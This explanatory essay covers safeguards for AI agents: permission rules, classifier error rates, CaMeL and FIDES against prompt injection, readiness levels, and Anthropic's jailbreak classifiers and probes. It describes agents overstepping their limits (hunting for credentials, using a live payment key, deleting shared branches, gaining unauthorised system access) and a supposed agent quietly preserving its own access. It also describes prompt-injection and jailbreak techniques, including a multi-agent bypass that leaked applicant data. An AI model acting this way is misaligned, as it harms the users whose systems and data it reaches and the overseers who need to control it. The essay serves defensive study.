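# When research safeguards are ready for production, and layered defence for AI agents that run unsupervised

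## What AI agents do and how their actions cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, over many steps. Given one instruction, it may edit a program's files, run the tests, search the web and publish the result. Developers add safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Many safeguards start out in research, where they work on a test set that the researchers chose. How agents act and how their actions go wrong affect whether people can rely on a safeguard in a product, and whether an agent behind several safeguards can run unsupervised.

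### From request to action

People use the word "agent" loosely. *Building effective agents* (December 2024), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for systems in which the model itself directs the steps and picks the tools. If a programmer has fixed the path in advance and the model only fills in each step, Anthropic calls the system a workflow. A simple chatbot stops after it answers, but an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), which keeps the same definition, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person's input.

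A tool call is a single action that an agent requests, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a page. The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a cycle that starts when an application sends the model the user's message with a list of tools and the input format each one accepts. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then either requests another call or gives its final answer.

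Ordinary software can therefore refuse an agent's request before it is executed. Who controls that software depends on where the tool runs. If the tool runs on the developer's side, the developer's application can inspect every call. If Anthropic hosts the tool, as with web search, Anthropic's servers have usually finished the operation before the application receives any sign of it, so a developer who objects to such calls has little choice but to leave the tool off.

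Permissions are the rules that determine which calls the software runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a developer's own machine, with access to files, the command line and the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks each call against the user's "deny" rules, then the "ask" rules, then the "allow" rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A rule that denies every command for a cloud service therefore overrides a narrower rule that allows one harmless command for it. When an "ask" rule matches, Claude Code shows the user the command to accept or decline. Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction such as "don't touch the live site" influences what the model attempts but does not change the rules.

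Anthropic acknowledges that a "deny" rule is not a security boundary around a program, because the rule matches the text of a command and a differently written command can often start the same program. A firmer boundary requires a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. When no rule settles a call, the outcome often depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, a person approves or rejects the call. In auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the usual starting mode, a classifier model allows or blocks it. Another mode skips nearly all the checks.

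### A coding agent left overnight

Suppose a developer at a small web shop asks a coding agent at seven in the evening to move the shop's code to the new version of its payment library, get the tests to pass, and tidy up along the way. Then she goes home. The agent has access to the repository she shares with her colleagues, which holds the project's code and its full history. It also has web access for reading documentation, a token for uploading changes to the shared repository, and a password for a test database. Other keys sit in configuration files on the same machine because nobody has removed them. By morning the agent will have made several hundred tool calls, and no person will have approved any of them, though someone may review them later.

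If she had put the same problem to a chatbot, the worst result would have been bad advice, which she could have read before using it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), attributes the difference to the intermediate steps. An agent's plans, tool calls and stored notes can each affect the outside world before it gives a final answer, and a small early error can lead to a consequential action. If the agent mistakes another database for the test database at eight o'clock, it has eleven hours to act on that mistake.

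### Four causes, and misuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. In the overnight case, the payment tests fail with a login error. The agent searches the configuration files, finds a key to the shop's live payment account and uses it, and the tests pass. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. In other logged cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a production database, which a live service depends on. Such behaviour is hard to detect because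 the agent's reasoning isn't hostile. It looks like competent problem-solving, but it includes actions the user never thought to forbid.

An honest mistake is an error about what an action will affect. For example, an agent that wants a clean test run might empty a database with "staging" in its name, a usual label for a rehearsal copy, without realising that another team is using it. In practice, honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In one entry in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness but also describes it as a misinterpreted instruction, so it could as easily be classed as a mistake. The distinction depends on what the agent believed, which nobody observes directly.

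In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. For example, the agent might open a forum page for help with the payment library, follow instructions that an attacker planted there for AI agents, and send the shop's configuration file, including its keys, to a stranger. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

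A misaligned model, in the strict sense of Anthropic's list, pursues a goal of its own. Among hundreds of legitimate edits, the overnight agent might slip in one that preserves its access to the shop's systems after the developer withdraws its credentials. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. In September, it used the word more broadly. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic called their conduct misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Recklessness while pursuing an assigned task is closer to overeagerness than to pursuing a private goal, so readers cannot tell from the word "misalignment" alone whether a model was overeager or had a goal of its own.

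The same deletion could have any of these four causes, and Anthropic's response to all of them is to block the action. The cause still matters to whoever designs the block, because attackers adapt to safeguards and a misaligned model might too, while mistakes do not.

In misuse, the user is the source of the harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates misuse from misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, and includes careless users as well as malicious ones. If the developer tells her agent to break into a competitor's shop and it complies, the agent is neither overeager nor mistaken. A check that compares each action with her request will find no mismatch. Detecting misuse requires judging the request itself against a policy on what the system may help with.

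Some cases fit more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 retries. Because the employee had typed the prompt, any check on user intent would have treated the theft as authorised. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on the files Claude could reach would have prevented it.

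### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest chance to prevent harm is during training, when a developer can teach a model to disregard planted instructions, or to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic, for example, includes ambiguous situations in training and rewards Claude for pausing in them. A trained agent can still take harmful actions, because training only changes what it tends to do. Anthropic reports that, on a public benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the defence.

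Software can also scan a web page or file before the model reads it, and attach a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. On the overnight run, this might neutralise the forum page. It would not stop the agent from using the live payment key, because no hostile text was involved in that.

Permission rules, human approval and action classifiers belong at the point where the agent asks to act. They can stop it from searching for keys or emptying the database, whatever led it to try. Qi and colleagues also check the agent's plan before it carries out any of it. In Claude Code's version of this check, the user reads and edits the whole plan in advance, which suits a developer about to leave the office better than a long series of prompts.

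Harm also depends on what the environment permits. If the live payment key had never been on that machine, the agent could not have used it, whether a bad guess, an attacker or the developer herself had led it to try. Hard limits on files, networks and credentials are attractive because they hold without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour. But they also get in the way of legitimate work. For example, an agent with no network access cannot read the payment library's documentation.

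The last place to limit harm is after the agent has acted. Logs let a person or a monitoring program reconstruct what happened overnight, the repository's history lets the developer undo a bad edit, and she can cancel a stolen key, but she cannot take back a file that has already left her systems. The log won't necessarily alert her either. Anthropic points out that after a successful injection, the record may show only an authorised request that went through.

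### False positives and misses

Any safeguard that allows or blocks actions can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Its miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it allows. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other.

In a hypothetical example with invented counts, the shop's developers collect 10,100 tool calls over many nights and label them by hand, 10,000 as harmless and 100 as harmful. A classifier gives every call a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score at or above a threshold.

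| Blocks calls scoring at least | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | False positive rate | Harmful calls let through (of 100) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 9% | 4 | 4% |
| 50 | 150 | 1.5% | 11 | 11% |
| 80 | 30 | 0.3% | 25 | 25% |

Every row uses the same classifier with a different threshold. One rate falls as the other rises because the scores of harmless and harmful calls overlap. Deleting a branch that the agent created and deleting a colleague's branch are nearly the same command, and both might score around 60, so a threshold of 50 stops both and a threshold of 80 lets both through. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the developers would need a classifier that distinguishes the two deletions, perhaps by using a record of who created the branch. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show a similar trade-off. A slower second check of the calls that a first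 filter had blocked cut the false positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

Because harmful calls are rare, most of the calls a classifier blocks can be harmless. At a threshold of 20, the classifier blocks 996 calls, of which 96 are harmful, so a developer who looks into a block will find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. At 80, it blocks 105 calls, of which 75 are harmful, but it lets a quarter of the harmful calls through.

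If 400 harmless calls reach the classifier in one night, the strictest setting wrongly blocks about 36 of them and the loosest about one. A developer could clear a wrong block in seconds during the day, but overnight the agent has to find a workaround or stop, and 36 workarounds may take up most of the night. When the classifier misses a harmful call, the damage depends on what the call can reach. A miss rate of 25 percent might be tolerable for an agent that holds only the password to a disposable test database, but it would be reckless for one that can charge customers' cards.

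## What separates a research prototype from a production safety system

The shop's classifier, with its table of invented rates, is a research prototype, meaning a safeguard that works under conditions its developers chose and that nobody relies on yet. The developers picked the nights, labelled the calls and tried out thresholds at leisure. People rely on a production safety system in real use, and it has an owner, a measured error rate and a plan for when it fails. You can't tell from the code alone which of the two a safeguard is. If the developers connected their classifier to the overnight agent tomorrow without changing a line, it would no longer be a prototype, because someone would be relying on it, but it wouldn't be a production system either, because nobody would own it or know what happens when it crashes.

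### Outside the test set

A test set holds only the cases its creators thought of or happened to collect. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) criticises developers for typically training and testing models on a handful of curated datasets without allowing for the inputs the models will get later. The shop's classifier may never have been trained or tested on a tool call that carries ten thousand lines of log output. Google DeepMind had this problem with its misuse probes for Gemini, which are small classifiers that run on the model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

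Some unforeseen inputs come from people who want to get past the safeguard. If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks, someone who can make a hundred independent attempts still has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the safeguard, should do better than repetition. A high score against a fixed list of known attacks therefore measures resistance only to those attacks. Before relying on a safeguard, a team needs test results from people who had time to study it and tried to beat it.

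Whether a safeguard stays switched on often depends on its cost and the delay it adds. A two-second check adds about 13 minutes to an overnight run of 400 tool calls, which nobody will notice if the run is unattended, but a developer watching the screen would. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a comparably capable model to monitor every exchange could double the cost.

Gaps in coverage are easier to overlook, because a test set usually includes only the route the safeguard monitors. If the shop's classifier inspects commands but not web requests, a stolen key can be sent out in a web request. A more accurate classifier wouldn't close that gap or the one left by tools that run on Anthropic's servers.

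A safeguard may crash, run out of time or receive input it can't read. Researchers testing a prototype can restart the experiment, but a production team has to decide in advance whether the safeguard will fail open, letting actions through, or fail closed, blocking them. Failing closed at nine in the evening may leave the agent stuck until morning. Failing open lets the work continue, but without an alarm the developer may never learn that the check was missing.

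Changing the model can undo this work. A probe reads the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. A classifier that reads only tool calls will still run, but the new model may make different kinds of calls, and the old error rates no longer apply. Lavin and colleagues recommend a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases for testing each new model. They also want each component assigned to named people, and their sample record lists an owner and a reviewer on both the research and product sides. For a safeguard, the owner is whoever answers the alarms and has the authority to stop the agent. How many alarms that person can answer depends on the false positive rate and, even more, on how rare real attacks are.

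### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Suppose an AI service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. A detector blocks 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 0.2 percent of the exchanges it blocks are harmful (9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000)).

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of blocks that are correct |
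|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05 percent, spares 4,500 people a wrongful block, but more than 98 percent of blocks are still mistakes. Better detection hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all ten harmful exchanges at that false positive rate, only about 2 percent of its blocks would be correct.

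This problem did not show up in the shop's test set because one call in 101 there was harmful, so 71 percent of the blocks at a threshold of 80 were correct. At the same two error rates, the classifier would block about 3,000 harmless exchanges out of the million and catch 7.5 harmful ones. Only about one block in 400 would be correct, because harmful exchanges are much rarer there.

Whether 500 wrong blocks in a million exchanges are tolerable depends on what a block does. Wrongly refusing one answer is a nuisance, but if each block closed the user's account, 98 of every 100 closures would be wrong. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, a detector with a 0.5 percent false-positive rate creates about 420 hours of work per million exchanges, and one with a 0.05 percent rate creates about 42.

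A team also has to measure its false positive rate precisely enough for these calculations to be useful. If a detector makes no false positives in n harmless test cases, a common statistical rule of thumb is that the team can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05 percent, the team would need about 6,000 harmless cases from real traffic with no false positives. Shadow deployment, in which the detector runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them, can supply those cases. It is much less useful for measuring the miss rate, because someone would have to find the harmful exchanges that the detector missed.

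### Deployed, production-ready, effective

A safeguard is deployed if it is running in real use, production-ready if it passes the tests above for a stated use, and effective if it reduces the harm it targets. People often use these three terms interchangeably.

A company can deploy a safeguard in an afternoon without measuring anything, so deployment doesn't show that it is ready for production. A production-ready safeguard may also never be deployed, because in Lavin and colleagues' process a team decides whether to go ahead only after showing that the technology works in its final form. Even a keyword filter with an owner, a tested fallback and a measured miss rate could miss 60 percent of what it is meant to catch. Effectiveness also depends on how attackers respond. Google has deployed its Gemini probes against misuse, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly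 reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A safeguard can also be effective in a strong sense before anyone depends on it. CaMeL is the best-known example among defences for agents.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) is a defence against prompt injection that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It keeps the user's request separate from the contents of emails or web pages, rather than trying to recognise attacks. An ordinary agent receives both in one stream of text, and no known method reliably makes a model obey instructions from the user while ignoring those in the emails or web pages.

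The starting point was a 2023 design by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes both this design and CaMeL. In the 2023 design, a "privileged" model sees the user's request and can use tools, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the document's name and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps without seeing the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the two details. A planted instruction in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so that the agent sends the document to the attacker.

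CaMeL closes that gap with ordinary software. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step involves reading untrusted text. The program can require the quarantined model's result to be of a fixed type, such as an email address. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and anything computed from a tagged value inherits its tags. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which might allow the agent to read email at any time but to send it only to trusted recipients. Bob's address came from the notes, so unless the user's policy already lists it as trusted, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

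*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the sequence of tool calls stays within a plan that only the user's instruction and other trusted information can determine. Untrusted data can select among the program's existing branches but can't add new ones. The policies separately restrict which data may go into each call. Because these protections don't depend on detecting an attack, an attacker gains nothing by rewording it, whereas no detector can guarantee that rewording will fail.

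However, CaMeL does not guarantee that an agent is safe. It was built to address only one of the four causes of harm that Anthropic lists, and a planted note can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary. The design also relies on the privileged model, so if that model misreads the request or goes further than the user wanted, CaMeL will run the resulting program unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

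#### What the guarantee costs

The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data. Published accounts disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance there. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance "comparable", and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss comparatively modest. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that, with policy checks on, it blocked every attack but its task completion collapsed. With the checks off, injections got through, including in 138 of 141 trials in one category of tests on the model MiMo-v2.5.

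Differences in configuration probably explain much of the disagreement. Without policies, CaMeL still fixes the plan in advance and can complete more tasks, but it no longer controls where data goes. A task-completion figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies were in force. Peters-Gill and colleagues used none in their experiments, partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary.

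This approach does not work for some tasks. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the untrusted data is supposed to determine the actions. In two of the reruns without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program to carry out whatever the file requested, and the attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's evaluation had met the same case and placed it outside the threat model, the set of attacks a defence claims to handle. That is a reasonable position for researchers, but users will keep making such requests.

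The overnight coding job has a similar difficulty, because its next step depends on which test failed and what the error message said, and a program written before the job starts can't have a branch for every case. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts this loss of flexibility. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. It also argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

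#### What its authors claim

The CaMeL paper calls its design a practical defence but, in passages that Willison quotes, says it does not solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain security policies, and those who face constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything. A benchmark doesn't measure these problems of ownership and false alarms. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of what companies would need in order to adopt it, adds that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, and that these prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

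The most serious problem to emerge since then is that CaMeL's guarantee can hold for each agent in a system without holding for the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The coordinator correctly treated the database contents as untrusted, but then included a summary of them in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

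The repair sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the repair. Even a benchmark average as low as 0.2 percent can conceal a flaw that one well-placed attack can exploit every time. The repair lowers task completion somewhat, but less with more capable models, so switching to a more capable model may help this kind of safeguard, whereas it would break a probe.

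### FIDES, and what reached products

Microsoft has brought a related design closer to users. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also tracks where data came from but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that records who may see it. When the agent reads something untrusted, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and fixed rules then block consequential tool calls. To avoid this, FIDES can hide untrusted text in a variable and let a quarantined model answer questions about it. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker very little influence over the agent, so a designer can let the agent see the answer and carry on.

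In tests on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections and FIDES for 21 without its policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded, once Costa and colleagues had examined by hand the three that the benchmark's automatic scoring still counted. The price was in completed tasks, measured here with no attack under way:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
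|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic agent. This holds if the basic agent is subject to the same checks. Compared with the unprotected agent that a company would be replacing, FIDES lost almost half the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the agent had to read a file and then make a payment on the file's instructions. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

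The labels in this test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets. That gives a clean baseline, but a company labelling its own systems has no list of what attackers will target.

FIDES has since entered a product, in a limited sense. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that it was an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, where users have to switch it on. This version covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server, and Microsoft still calls the work prototypes. Neither announcement gives an error rate from real use.

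The Agent Framework version does have some of the features a production system needs. It logs every call it blocks, and Microsoft's documentation describes a dry-run setting, which is a form of shadow deployment. Microsoft advises developers to turn on enforcement once the false positive rate is acceptable, so each developer has to measure that rate and decide what is acceptable.

The May announcement and the documentation differ on how FIDES treats output from a tool that a developer forgot to label. According to the announcement, FIDES treats the output as trusted and public, so it fails open. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed. That is correct for integrity, but if the tool returns secrets, FIDES still treats them as public, so the rule against leaking private data doesn't apply to them.

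According to the announcement, once untrusted text enters an agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. This is the most awkward of the disclosed limitations for an overnight agent. If the agent reads a forum page at eight in the evening and the rules require approval for file edits in an untrusted run, it may spend the next eleven hours requesting approval while the developer is asleep. Keeping the page in a variable outside the agent's context avoids this, but the agent then has to work from a second model's summary.

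#### What a "research preview" label tells users

Companies attach labels such as "research preview", "beta" or, for FIDES, "experimental" to features like this. None of these terms has a fixed technical meaning. Users can reasonably infer that the feature will change and that the company expects to find faults in it, but not how often it errs, which routes it leaves uncovered, whether it fails open, or whether anyone is watching the alarms. For FIDES, they have to learn what they can about these from Microsoft's separate list of limitations. It also matters what the label applies to. A company that calls an agent a preview may be describing the agent's abilities, but a person who leaves it running overnight relies on its safeguards just as heavily as if it had no label.

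#### Chrome's critic

Research can also reach a product in part, as it did in Google's Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) introduced the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini-based model that vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of each proposed action and no unfiltered web content, an arrangement that Parker credits partly to CaMeL. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. Chrome uses CaMeL's separation of trusted from untrusted text without its guarantee, because the critic is a model and can misjudge an action. Google also uses other safeguards, including limits on which sites the agent may use, though Parker acknowledges that even those limits launched in a simpler form than the full design.

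### Readiness levels and adversaries

Engineers had ways to describe how close a prototype was to being a product long before AI agents existed. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in its operating environment. Lavin and colleagues adapted these levels into a 0-to-9 scale for machine learning, with a formal review at each level.

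On this scale, sample or synthetic data and untidy code are fine at level 1. Level 2 may rely on public benchmarks and simulations, but level 4 requires real, representative data. At level 5, researchers hand the work to a product team. Projects often stall at this step, and many companies skip it. Levels 6 and 7 cover product-quality code and integration with existing systems. At level 8, the team runs the model in shadow mode before deciding whether to launch, and level 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring. If the team then changes any component, the system has to go back to level 7 or earlier.

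The published AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES are level 2 evidence by this standard, even though Microsoft now distributes the FIDES code in a product toolkit. The scale helps reveal such mismatches between evidence and release, and it covers most of the tests for a production system: real inputs, ownership, monitoring and model changes.

The framework handles adversaries poorly. Level 6 uses adversarial examples as additional data to check whether slightly altered inputs change the model's output, but the level descriptions never call for testing by an opponent who studies the finished system and tries to defeat it. The monitoring at level 9 looks for drift in the data, such as a supplier changing a file format. A spacecraft part that survives a vacuum test will face the same vacuum next year, but attackers learn from what a safeguard blocks. The safeguard can therefore lose effectiveness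 even if none of its components change, and the rule for sending it back to an earlier level never applies.

Lavin and colleagues also rate a system at the level of its least mature part. This is sensible for most engineering, but it can still rate a system too highly. In the three CaMeL agents, the weakness was in the connection between sound parts.

*RAIL* (2026), a paper on rating readiness automatically, describes a framework built after defence experts called the classical readiness levels ineffective for AI. The framework adds minimum thresholds for areas such as governance, data and justified confidence, and some commercially mature systems at NASA's level 9 scored as low as 1 on it. More dimensions would help in rating a safeguard too, but the rating for resistance to attack would also need a date, a record of who attacked it and what they knew, and a rule that a new kind of attack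 requires a new assessment even when the system hasn't changed.

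## Two misuse detectors that went from research into products

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each taken a misuse detector from research into a product and published how they did it. Anthropic's detector mainly targets attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google's targets attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic started with classifiers that resisted attacks well but used too much compute and refused too many harmless requests, while Google started with probes that used little compute but failed on long prompts. Both ended up with much the same design, in which a probe checks everything and a language model checks the few percent of cases where the probe's result is doubtful.

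### Anthropic's 2025 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain, because someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers about nearly all of the many steps in building a weapon.

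The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden content. A language model used the list to generate synthetic prompts and replies, and the team added variety by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data, one to screen the user's prompt and another to screen the model's reply as it appeared and cut it off at any point if needed. The team could cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new training data.

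The figures usually quoted for this version are 23.7 percent more computation and a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals, but they don't describe the prototype that people attacked. About 183 active participants, out of 405 invited, spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No submission answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

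Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on a list limited to chemical weapons and ran automated tests on them. The resulting system refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. Both overhead figures belong to this later system. The 0.38-point figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. In early 2025, Anthropic therefore had one system that had withstood human attackers and another that refused few enough requests to be usable.

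The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak submitted against the prototype to a fault in the service, which had briefly kept sending text after the classifier flagged it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also mentions one genuine universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme on the earlier classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so this jailbreak probably came from a later round of testing.

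### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began work on the next version by looking for weaknesses in the old one, and found two classes of attack that got through. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request among harmless material so that no single piece looks suspicious. Output obfuscation disguises the reply so that it looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt. The old system was vulnerable to both because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the reply.

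Attackers who use such disguises get less accurate answers from the model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack of this type and to 49 percent under another. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced accuracy even less.

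Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then judges each new stretch of the reply in the context of that prompt. The team found that its existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. But the exchange classifier is larger than the model that previously checked replies, so the system needed 50 percent more compute.

To test each version, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier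 worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Language models graded the answers, so these counts partly depend on the grader. In the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading, for instance by earning points for length alone, rather than defeating the classifiers. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) graded the same 3,600 responses with different models, keeping the prompts and marking scheme fixed. Three small models often used as graders did not clearly distinguish neighbouring categories of compliance, which changes the success rate that a study reports. Anthropic's grading is more elaborate, with several model calls for each answer, but a stricter or looser threshold than "half the detail" would still have produced different counts.

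### The two-stage cascade

A cascade reduces the compute needed for screening. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a second classifier that uses more compute. In Anthropic's design, only the second classifier can block. A false alarm by the first therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the team can set the first classifier's threshold low. But the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one doesn't pass on, so the cascade misses at least as many attacks as the first classifier.

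If a light check uses c compute per exchange, a heavy check uses C, and a share f of traffic reaches the heavy check, the average compute per exchange is c + f × C. In Anthropic's cascade, c was about a third of C and f was about 10 percent, so the average was 0.33C + 0.10C, or 0.43C. The light check accounts for 77 percent of that. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer heavy classifier and a more efficient pipeline account for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

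Participants in the bounty programme, which offered rewards of up to $35,000, made 569,000 queries against this system and found five high-risk vulnerabilities. None of these worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team thanks the UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but does not say whether they were the experts in the footnote.

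### Linear probes

With the cascade in place, the lightweight check accounted for most of the remaining computation, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

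Scores from a simple probe jump from one token to the next, and a single false spike would block a reply. During training, the team therefore averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that only sustained suspicious text would count. The live system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which has a similar effect and requires storing only one number.

A further difficulty is that each training exchange has one label for the whole text, although a harmful reply may open with several harmless paragraphs. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the opening. Anthropic's solution was to weight each token's error according to its smoothed score z:

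weight of token t = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

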